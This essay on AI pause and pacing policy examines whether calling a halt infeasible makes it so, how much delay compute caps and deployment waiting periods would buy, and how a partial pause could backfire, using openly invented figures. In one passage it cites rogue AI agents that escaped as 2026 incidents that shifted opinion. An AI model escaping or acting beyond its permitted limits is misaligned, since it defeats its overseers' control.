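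Calling a policy infeasible does more to make it so when the speaker is someone whose cooperation the policy needs. In the earlier example, each of four company heads thought each of the others was 50% likely to join a pause, which gave a 12.5% chance that all three would. If one of those three had called a pause impossible, and so seemed only 10% likely to join, that chance would have fallen to 2.5%. When Amodei ruled out a pause in 2025, the other companies could take his statement partly as a forecast that a pause would not happen and partly as notice that Anthropic would not join one.

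### Experts who keep quiet about what they want

In 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture described a line of reasoning that they said they had heard from too many AI safety researchers, investors and politicians. It has four steps:

1. It would be great if progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, stopped, but that is infeasible.
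2. I will therefore argue for something feasible, even if it isn't ideal.
3. If I state a belief or endorse a policy that sounds too extreme, people will take me less seriously on the feasible proposals.
4. I will therefore be tactical in what I say, while avoiding outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour criticized researchers who privately wanted a halt but publicly praised responsible scaling policies, under which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They called this lying, because it predictably leads people to believe something false. They also thought it was a terrible strategy. When they asked for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed, and they blamed these researchers for that impression. They told anyone who felt trapped by the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider respectable, that "YOU ARE the Overton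 window".

One commenter gave an example from 2023. A senator asked Sam Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then moved on to jobs. Altman's answer was also about jobs. When another witness pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was causing "significant harm to the world" and did not mention extinction. The commenter considered this a lie of omission. But the exchange is weak evidence for the four-step chain, because a chief executive has commercial reasons to avoid the word "extinction" whether or not he thinks a halt is feasible.

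Other replies challenged the accusation. One pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't hide that she prefers $20. This is right, and it shows that the problem is in the fourth step rather than the second. A commenter who had worked in animal advocacy doubted that any social movement had succeeded without compromise and tactful persuasion. Another suggested that Leahy and Alfour were useful as a radical flank, a group whose strong demands make moderate ones look reasonable. Members of a radical flank have to say what they want, though not every moderate has to join them.

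The most serious reply was that many of the silent experts might not want a halt. Someone asked whether most people at AI laboratories and at Open Philanthropy believed that all progress should stop, and worried that activists would treat honest disagreement as dishonesty. Leahy and Alfour reported private conversations but didn't say how many. The anonymous Delphi panel of European experts is slightly better evidence, since far more of its members considered severe restrictions desirable than considered them likely. That fits the first step, but nobody compared the panellists' answers with what they said in public.

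Leahy and Alfour singled out the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for his silence, but a commenter noted that he had just published his view. Christiano thought that a long, global and well-enforced pause would significantly reduce the risk if the world were united behind that aim. He added that it was not, and that governments seemed unlikely to adopt such a pause without much clearer evidence of danger. He also thought a pause by the West alone would have more ambiguous effects. He thus stated his ideal policy, judged its feasibility and explained why he supported something else. Anyone can do the same without lying or giving up on compromise.

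If experts wait for each other to speak, a policy can seem to have much less support than it does. Suppose that 60 out of 100 experts privately favour a halt. Ten will say so regardless, 20 will speak once at least 15 others have, and 30 will speak once at least 30 others have. Only the first ten speak, so politicians conclude that a halt has little support. But if five of the most cautious 30 speak early, the total reaches 15, which prompts the group of 20 to speak, and then the remaining 25. The number who publicly support a halt rises from 10 to 60, although nobody has changed their mind.

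The economist Timur Kuran studied this pattern in politics. According to the summary of his work in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a regime that survives because citizens misjudge each other's views can collapse suddenly once they discover how many others dislike it. The July 2026 letter from employees of frontier companies may likewise have suddenly revealed a hidden majority, but many signers may instead have changed their minds during the year, as Amodei says he did.

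### Support that people underestimate

Politicians and voters can also misjudge each other. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults in spring 2021 to guess what percentage of Americans worried about climate change and what percentage supported each of four climate policies. They compared the guesses with polls from the same year that had described the policies in the same words.

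Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported each climate policy, but Americans guessed, on average, that only 37% to 43% did. For a carbon tax, support was 67% and the average guess was 37%. Both Democrats and Republicans guessed too low, and people with doctorates were hardly more accurate than people who had never finished high school. Earlier research found that many congressional staff underestimated support for limits on carbon pollution in their own districts.

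Sparkman and colleagues suggest that these mistakes could be self-fulfilling, because people who think they are in a minority talk less about an issue and feel pressure to conform. But their survey measured only what people believed about each other, not how those beliefs affected policy. President Biden signed the largest climate law in American history a week before the study appeared, so the misperception did not make major legislation impossible. The guesses may also be more accurate than they seem. People can tell a pollster they support a policy without having to pay for it, and a respondent who guessed 37% may have been counting only those who would accept a higher fuel bill.

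Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated* describes a larger survey, in which researchers working with the Gallup World Poll interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. They asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many of their fellow citizens they thought would. Worldwide, 69% said they would, but the average guess was 43%. The average guess was too low in every country.

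People who guessed that more of the others would pay were also more likely to be willing to pay themselves, by 0.46 percentage points for each extra point in their guess. If the guesses caused the willingness, correcting the full 26-point gap would raise willingness by about 12 points. But people also tend to assume that others are like them, so their own willingness may partly cause their guesses, in which case the gain would be smaller.

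Researchers have measured what Americans want from AI policy, but there does not seem to be a comparable study of what legislators think Americans want. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey, found majorities in both parties for five proposals to regulate AI, even though respondents saw some merit in the argument that rules could harm innovation. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 24% of Americans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as President Trump, the highest share for any policy. Many voters apparently don't yet link AI regulation with one party, so a legislator can't infer those voters' views on it from how they vote.

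Officials may not hear those views through formal channels either. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) reports that fewer than 1% of citizens took part in AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia, and that officials rarely showed whether the comments had affected their decisions.

For this route to block an AI law, legislators would have to underestimate support for it and be willing to vote differently if someone corrected them. The first condition looks doubtful by late 2026, after a year of widely reported polls and an election in which both parties campaigned on AI. Legislators may know what most voters want and still doubt that the issue will decide many people's votes. Another opinion poll would do little to change that doubt.

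### Tools that nobody pays for

A judgment about verification can be self-fulfilling even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion of a rival or of voters. Suppose that secure monitoring hardware would take four years to develop, and that a treaty attempted in 2030 would have a 60% chance of success with the hardware and 20% without it. A funder who thinks an attempt is 5% likely should expect the hardware to raise the chance of a treaty by two percentage points, which may well be worth paying for. If the funder instead dismisses the treaty as infeasible and doesn't fund the hardware, negotiators in 2030 will have only a 20% chance of success. They will probably fail, which will seem to confirm the funder's judgment.

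This route works only if money is the main obstacle, the work would take too long if it started only once governments wanted it, and nobody else will pay for it. Secure hardware meets the second condition, since Ansari expects it to take years to develop and spread. It's less clear that money is the main obstacle, because some of the tools may be impossible to build at any price.

In the test-ban dispute, a pessimistic judgment helped make the policy more feasible. When American experts doubted that they could detect underground tests, their government paid for seismology research that largely removed the doubt. This happened because the experts had identified a specific problem that seismologists could work on, and because the government wanted to detect Soviet tests anyway. An expert who says only that an AI halt is "unverifiable" gives engineers much less to work on than one who says that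 nobody has built a tamper-proof meter for chips.

The climate researchers Jewell and Cherp similarly advise people who assess feasibility not to restrict their audience's choices by ruling options out too early, and not to suggest that the audience controls more than it does. The equivalent in AI is what Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", which means giving governments the ability to slow AI down in case they get stronger evidence that they must. A funder can support building that ability while thinking that governments will probably never use it.

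### Does talk of a race create one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the dangers of an actual AI race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. Both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They accepted that the language of a race partly reflected real events, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing ambitious national goals. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also argued that the story of an arms race was mistaken and was creating new risks.

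Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since made a stronger claim, calling the race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which quotes him and is by one of his co-authors, argues that China's government has mainly been trying to spread useful AI through its economy. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government has not gathered the country's compute into one project, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would require. American companies have used the race to argue for government contracts and against regulation. Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

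The article also contains some direct evidence of harm. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the new American AI plan, which says that the United States is in a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Merton thought that belief in an "inevitable" war could help cause one in the same way, with each side treating the other's defensive moves as offensive. American export controls on chips may have had a similar effect by giving China another reason to develop its own.

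According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to a set of essays published by Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) think the story of an AI race is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can make itself come true by narrowing political choices.

Part of the race would exist whatever people called it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects the idea that one winner will take everything, but also reports that a group of Chinese models released early in 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. Companies whose models are that similar in quality would compete for customers even if no politician had called it a race. China was also trying to make its own advanced chips years before the American export controls of 2022.

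Talk of a race doesn't seem to determine policy either. Transformer describes how the Biden administration used the race to justify keeping chips from China, while officials under Trump used it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible. Since the same argument has been used for opposite policies, politicians are probably using it partly to defend what they already wanted. It also didn't stop the United States and China from agreeing on a hotline for AI incidents in September 2026. There is therefore good evidence that race talk makes restraint harder, but not that it created the competition.

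### Limits on what words can do

Predictions cannot affect some obstacles, just as they cannot affect Halley's comet, which was Merton's example. Better algorithms will make a fixed compute cap less effective, however confident its supporters are. A president who thinks the danger from AI is small will also see little reason to accept a halt, even if every expert calls one feasible.

In a stag hunt, optimism helps only if both sides share it, so false optimism can do damage too. Suppose the true chance that a rival will hold back is 40%, but campaigners persuade your government that it is 60%. Your government holds back and gets an average payoff of 0.35, when it would have got 0.40 by rushing. If the rival does rush, your government gets only 0.16, less than half of what it would have got in an open race.

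Campaigners also worry that demands which sound extreme will turn people against milder ones. Carlsmith says that attempts at restraint could cause backlash and polarisation without any matching gain in safety. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. But an ineffective message doesn't necessarily cause a backlash. To show a backlash, researchers would have to find that people who heard a call for a halt became less willing to support licensing than people who heard nothing. The same experiment could test the opposite theory, that a radical flank makes people more willing to support milder demands.

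Experts are also asked to sound more hopeful because pessimism might fulfil itself, but an expert who hides her doubts to keep a policy under consideration is being tactical in the same way as the people Leahy and Alfour criticised. She can avoid this by giving separate figures for the chance that the policy will be tried and the chance that it will succeed if tried. A low first figure is much less discouraging when people can see that it reflects reluctance to try the policy rather than a flaw in it.

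### What moved opinion in 2026

Several executives and legislators who had treated strong limits on AI as unrealistic were proposing them by the end of 2026. If campaigners changed their minds, then what people say about a policy's feasibility has a large effect on whether it is feasible, but the effect is smaller if incidents or faster AI progress persuaded them.

The people involved mostly cite events to explain the change. Amodei and Senator Schiff both pointed to rogue agents, and Amodei also pointed to faster progress. Campaigners had been making similar demands since 2023 without much success, which also suggests that something other than their campaigning changed. But politicians prefer to say that facts convinced them rather than pressure, and advocates may have drafted the legislation and explained what the incidents meant, while the incidents made the issue urgent. The effects of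 progress and incidents are also hard to separate, since more capable agents can do more damage when they escape.

Surveys taken before and after an event can help show its effect on opinion, but only if little else happens in between. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT made AI famous. Over that period, a majority of Republican officials came to support regulation. ChatGPT may have caused the change, but the open letter calling for a six-month pause also appeared between the two surveys, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AI progress from that of advocacy. The paper also notes that public concern about AI had apparently been growing for several years, so some of the opposition to fast AI development in 2026 was not new.

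Better evidence would come from places that experienced the same events but different amounts of campaigning. Suppose support for licensing rose by 12 points in congressional districts where safety groups advertised and by 9 points in similar districts where they didn't. Advertising would then account for about 3 of the 12 points, and events that everyone heard about would account for most of the other 9. Weekly polls could show whether opinion moved after an incident, after a letter or steadily as models improved. Researchers could also repeat the 2025 message test. If warnings about extinction now persuade more people than they did in the first test, events have probably made the public more receptive to an argument that campaigners were already making.

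On present evidence, incidents and AI progress probably did more than advocacy to change what executives and legislators would support. The pessimists of 2023 may therefore have harmed political will less than Leahy and Alfour feared. They could still have done harm more slowly, through their effect on research funding. Secure monitoring hardware takes years to develop, so if funders put off work on it in 2023 because they expected no political will, that work was still not done when some political will emerged in 2026.

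## Choosing between policies that could pass and policies that would suffice

Someone who can't tell whether a halt has a 5% or a 10% chance of adoption still has to decide what to support. Many people rely on a short argument: a halt is infeasible, so anyone who worries about AI should support something milder. The argument needs four premises:

1. Governments will almost certainly not adopt a halt, even if it would reduce the danger most.
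2. They may well adopt something milder.
3. The milder policy would reduce the danger by a worthwhile amount.
4. Campaigning for a halt would use up money, time or credibility that the milder policy needs.

A forecast that a halt is unlikely may be all a company needs to plan its budget, but a campaigner also needs to know how much she could raise the chance of one.

The claim that something milder could pass is hard to assess because "milder" covers very different policies. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day waiting period, while a 15% cap would cut research compute by more than three-quarters in Dean and Larsen's example. Evidence that companies will accept the wait is only weak evidence that they would accept the cap. People who cite the feasibility of the wait and the benefits of the cap are recommending a combination that neither policy offers.

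Even a policy that passes may not be enough. Carlsmith complains that some opponents of restraint admit humanity might need a lot of it to survive, yet their position for those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die". One can reply that a mild policy is still worth having if it prevents a catastrophe in other scenarios, where a few months make the difference. The strength of this reply depends on how much time the policy would gain.

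In November 2026, there was a dispute over whether the two campaigns compete. The blogger Scott Alexander supports working for a global pause, but he criticised a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which asks companies to stop even if others don't and asks their safety-minded employees to quit. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his argument that a global pause probably won't happen, that much of humanity's chance of survival therefore lies in making AI as safe as possible during a race, and that SURA would weaken this fallback. Mowshowitz agrees that the fallback matters, but thinks that educating politicians and developing verification tools help both plans. That seems right, though some choices do conflict, since a safety researcher who quits can no longer work on safety inside the company.

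### How much time milder measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long several measures would delay dangerous AI. The first three estimates in the table are medians from Lifland, and the last, which is not a median, is from Dean and Larsen.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
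| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; about 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 15% cap on research compute from January 2027 | About a year until rapid self-improvement |

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. Postponing it achieves little because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the figure of 2–3 days is slightly too low. A waiting period can delay AI by more than its own length, presumably because each generation of models has to wait before it can help build the next. Lifland's figures for the 60- to 90-day period assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version would cover only markedly stronger models, so it might delay AI less.

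The estimates for waiting periods come from the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI speeding up its own development. In the simulation, people, AI systems and experiments all help improve AI software. Better software produces more capable AI, which then does more of the research, but further improvements become harder to find. A waiting period slows this loop by making researchers use older AI, while a cap slows it by leaving less compute for experiments, AI researchers and training.

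Nobody knows how strong these effects are, so the group tries many possible values and reports the median result. Lifland says the figures for the 60- to 90-day period are highly uncertain. One important value, how much research depends on compute for experiments, comes from a poll of AI researchers.

A simpler formula gives a rough check on the estimate for the cap. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

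speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose a cap makes a company cut its research compute from 66% of its total to 15%. If its research labour stays the same, progress falls to about 51% of its former speed, and work that would have taken a year takes about two. If AI does all the research and loses compute in the same proportion, progress falls to 23% and the same work takes more than four years. A delay of about a year is therefore plausible, and the cap could achieve more once AI does most of the research. But a percentage cap lets research compute grow with the company. If total compute triples every year, research compute will return to its original level after about 16 months.

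*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different model, in which better software alone cannot cause runaway progress, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. If the time horizon doubled every four months, AI would need 20 months to go from one-day tasks to 32-day tasks, or 40 months with compute growing half as fast. A lasting limit on compute growth might therefore delay AI progress longer than any measure in the table, but the paper acknowledges that its assumption about software is contestable.

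Researchers also disagree about which milder measure would work best. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share is below 50% after accounting for the extra research compute that Anthropic had reason to add as its researchers became more productive. If he is right, limits on research compute look more promising, whereas METR's figure supports waiting periods, which keep the newest AI out of research.

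The AI Futures Project has a stake in these results. It wants a pause, so low estimates for milder measures support its case. Its highest estimate is also for a cap it designed. But it supports the waiting period even though it found that the effect would be small, and Dean and Larsen call the year their own cap would gain "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. Amodei's company has the opposite interest, since a pause would force it to stop.

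Amodei proposes a two-month waiting period, which achieves little even by his own standard of one or two extra years. He would let a regulator lengthen the wait substantially, so the proposal's effect depends largely on whether the regulator does so.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) gives a reason to think that safety could improve without much delay. In Gan's economic model, a company moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, without slowing its work on capabilities. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the Initial risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research reduced the risk by less than one additional percentage point. The 75% and 25% figures are assumptions, and the benefit depends on how much safety knowledge extra compute can produce. If safety research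 mainly needs time, as Lifland's "many years" suggests, the transfer would achieve less.

### An illustrative comparison

Suppose that a mild policy has a 50% chance of adoption and would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, while a halt would cut it by 15. These figures are invented. The mild policy is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 point on average. A halt with a chance p of adoption is worth 15p points, so it is the better bet if

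p > 1/15, or about 6.7%

The halt is worth 0.75 points at 5% and 1.5 points at 10%. The choice therefore depends on whether the figure is 5% or 10%, and nobody has shown they can judge that difference. Past results would help little, because there will never be enough similar proposals to tell the two figures apart.

The 6.7% threshold also depends on how much each policy would reduce the risk. The next table shows the minimum probability of passing at which a halt beats a mild policy that has a 50% chance of passing.

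| | Halt removes 5 points | Halt removes 15 points | Halt removes 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild policy removes 1 point | 10% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Mild policy removes 2 points | 20% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Mild policy removes 5 points | 50% | 17% | 8.3% |

Amodei expects modest delays to help a lot, which puts him near the bottom left of the table, while Lifland is nearer the top right. They could agree that a halt has a 10% chance of being adopted and still make opposite choices. In that case, a better forecast of what governments will do would not change either man's mind.

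Feasibility should settle the choice between two policies when they would achieve about the same. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate compute caps as about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, but if one turned out to be much more feasible, they would push for that one. This reasoning doesn't apply when one policy might remove 15 times as much risk as the other.

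The example also treats the choice as a bet on one policy, but a campaigner can usually change a policy's chance of adoption only slightly. Suppose a year's work would raise the chance of the mild policy from 50% to 52%, or the chance of a halt from 5% to 5.5%. The first increase is worth 0.04 points and the second 0.075, so she should work on the halt even though its chance of adoption is below 6.7%. With these benefits, working on the halt is better if she can raise its chance by more than about an eighth as much as she could raise the mild policy's.

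A government with room for both policies can pursue both. Suppose a halt has a 5% chance of passing and is worth 15 points, while the mild policy has a 50% chance and is worth 2 points, but adds nothing once a halt is in force. Pursuing both is then worth 0.05 × 15 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.7 points, compared with 0.75 points for the halt alone and 1 point for the mild policy alone.

### Stepping stones

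This calculation assumes that adopting one policy doesn't affect the chance of adopting the other. Supporters of milder rules often hope that these rules would make stricter ones more likely, because companies and officials would learn how to carry out the stricter ones. Dean and Larsen argue that legislators could write pacing rules faster if companies had already built and tested a system for disclosing how they use compute. With such a system, competitors could also trust a company that said it was slowing down, which might encourage them to do the same.

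A waiting period could work similarly. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Wang, 2026) suggests starting with ten days and possibly extending the period to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to find. The company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model and could use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use a version early. Once companies and auditors had a routine for ten days, a longer wait would require few new procedures, although it would burden the companies more.

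People who want a halt may worry that governments will adopt a mild rule and consider the problem solved. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss this danger in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had proposed a common limit on how well models may predict text until researchers can understand and monitor AI better. Larsen and colleagues think companies could still make dangerous progress through later stages of training. They support the limit anyway because a shared standard could later cover those stages, and they think this benefit most likely outweighs any crowding out of stronger policies.

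Suppose that adopting the mild policy ended any chance of a halt. With the invented figures, if that chance had been 5%, governments would lose 0.75 points on average and gain 2, so the mild policy would still be worth adopting. The loss would exceed the gain only if the chance had been above about 13%. People who consider a halt nearly hopeless therefore have little reason to oppose milder rules for fear of crowding it out.

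If the mild policy instead raised the chance of a halt from 5% to 15%, adopting it would be worth 3.2 points rather than 1.9. But after a first step, the next can take a long time. After the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, governments took another 33 years to agree on a comprehensive one.

### How a weak pause could backfire

The main argument against a weak pause is that it could make AI more dangerous later. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if everyone shared his views on the risks, the world would pause AI development. The pause would cover large training runs, chip production and work on better algorithms, and might last for decades. But he feared that campaigning for it would produce a "partial pause" instead.

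He described several ways this could happen. Researchers might move to countries without a pause. A ban on large training runs might leave people free to improve algorithms and make more chips, so that AI advanced extremely fast once the ban ended. If a law had many loopholes, careful people might leave AI development while less careful people carried on. The public might conclude that the campaigners had "cried wolf". One commenter on his post expected companies to continue in secret, which would encourage others to do the same.

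Larsen and colleagues note that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, a stock of unused progress that companies can exploit quickly when a limit ends. A limit on pretraining leaves unused algorithms, a compute cap leaves chips that a company could move back into research, and a waiting period leaves more capable models that a company has built but not yet used.

Suppose a limit stops progress for 12 months, and companies then take three months to catch up with where they would have been. They would make 15 months of progress in three, so safety researchers would have a fifth of the usual time to study each new ability. The extra year would make up for this only if researchers could use it to prepare. Larsen and colleagues also point out that companies might never catch up if governments kept the limit or lifted it gradually.

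Karnofsky thought a congressional ban on larger training runs that had broad public support would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first and other countries had not joined. He expected the ban to signal to other countries that the danger was serious, which would help close the gaps in enforcement and participation. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to overturn it, enforcement was patchy, and chips and algorithms kept improving. He had little confidence in either judgment, but they suggest that a pause's political support may matter more than how strict it is at first.

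### Which strategy to follow

In 2023 Karnofsky favoured conditional pauses, in which companies promise to stop if their models become dangerous before adequate protections exist. He thought people who considered the risk distant or small could support such promises, and that an immediate pause would attract a much narrower coalition. He also thought regulation was necessary and should be stricter than the companies' promises. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One commenter wondered how much these ties explained his preference.

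Karnofsky nevertheless thought that at least someone should campaign for a pause, partly to find out how feasible it is to mobilise the public. This is a good reason to attempt a policy that is unlikely to succeed, since forecasts can't show what happens when someone tries.

Grace (2026) is more willing to ask for a halt now. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, she argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. She thinks that badly designed rules will often just slow AI more than intended, which does little harm compared with a catastrophe. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to become permanent, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology with great benefits.

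Grace's argument works well if the main harm of a bad rule is delay, but Karnofsky's partial pause could speed AI up later. Restarting might also be harder than she expects. A commenter on Karnofsky's post guessed that AI would end up like nuclear power, with no easy way to reverse the public's alarm. Grace's own example of strep A vaccines shows that a stop can last for decades even when people are dying. But that stop did eventually end, and a delay of decades is still much better than extinction.

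Lifland would also ask for a pause immediately. If China refused a deal, he would resume development slowly and try to slow China down too. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, makes a similar case for a single company. The company would stop capabilities research and move its staff to safety work and products, then resume training if its pause didn't lead others to pause. This would test whether others will follow, with limited losses. But the company would have to decide when the test had failed, and Irving acknowledges that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence.

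Carlsmith puts more weight on building the ability to stop, so that governments can decide later with better evidence. Suppose, in another invented example, that there is a 30% chance that clear evidence of danger arrives in time, and a 50% chance that governments would then attempt a halt. If the attempt would succeed 20% of the time without monitoring tools and 60% of the time with them, building the tools raises the chance of a halt by this route from 3% to 9%, which is above the 6.7% threshold in the earlier comparison.

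The Institute for Progress proposes a conditional policy for automated AI research. Analysts would set thresholds for dangerous activities in advance, and a company that crossed one would have incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as new applications of AI. People who disagree about the danger can support such a rule, because those who expect AI to stay below the thresholds expect the incentives never to take effect. But waiting for evidence is risky, because it may come too late or officials may keep disputing whether a company has crossed a threshold.

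Countries that can halt AI development also need a way to resume it. Carlsmith points out that they would need to continue safety research during a halt and agree on when each further step was safe. Doing this together would be difficult without sharing algorithms and other secrets. He also worries that an international system for controlling AI could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. These are reasons to design any halt carefully, and they count against some strong halts, even ones that governments would accept.

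A third strategy is to slow AI in the United States first. This is attractive because Parrack estimates that the country has room to slow down, and because no foreign government has to agree. The AI Futures Project would start with the option that is easiest to carry out and move on to better but harder ones. Its simplest option is a temporary pause, which is easier to enforce than a cap but probably harder to get through Congress. Leicht would skip the pause and develop ways to control the speed of progress instead, because he thinks it would be a blunder to stop and then resume in a worse position.

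Dean and Larsen would use the year gained by their cap to put a more durable policy in place. A year is short for that, since the partial test ban and the INF Treaty each took five years or more to negotiate. The year would be much more useful if governments already had a draft treaty and trained inspectors when it began, so people who want to pace AI development domestically also have good reason to fund that preparation now.
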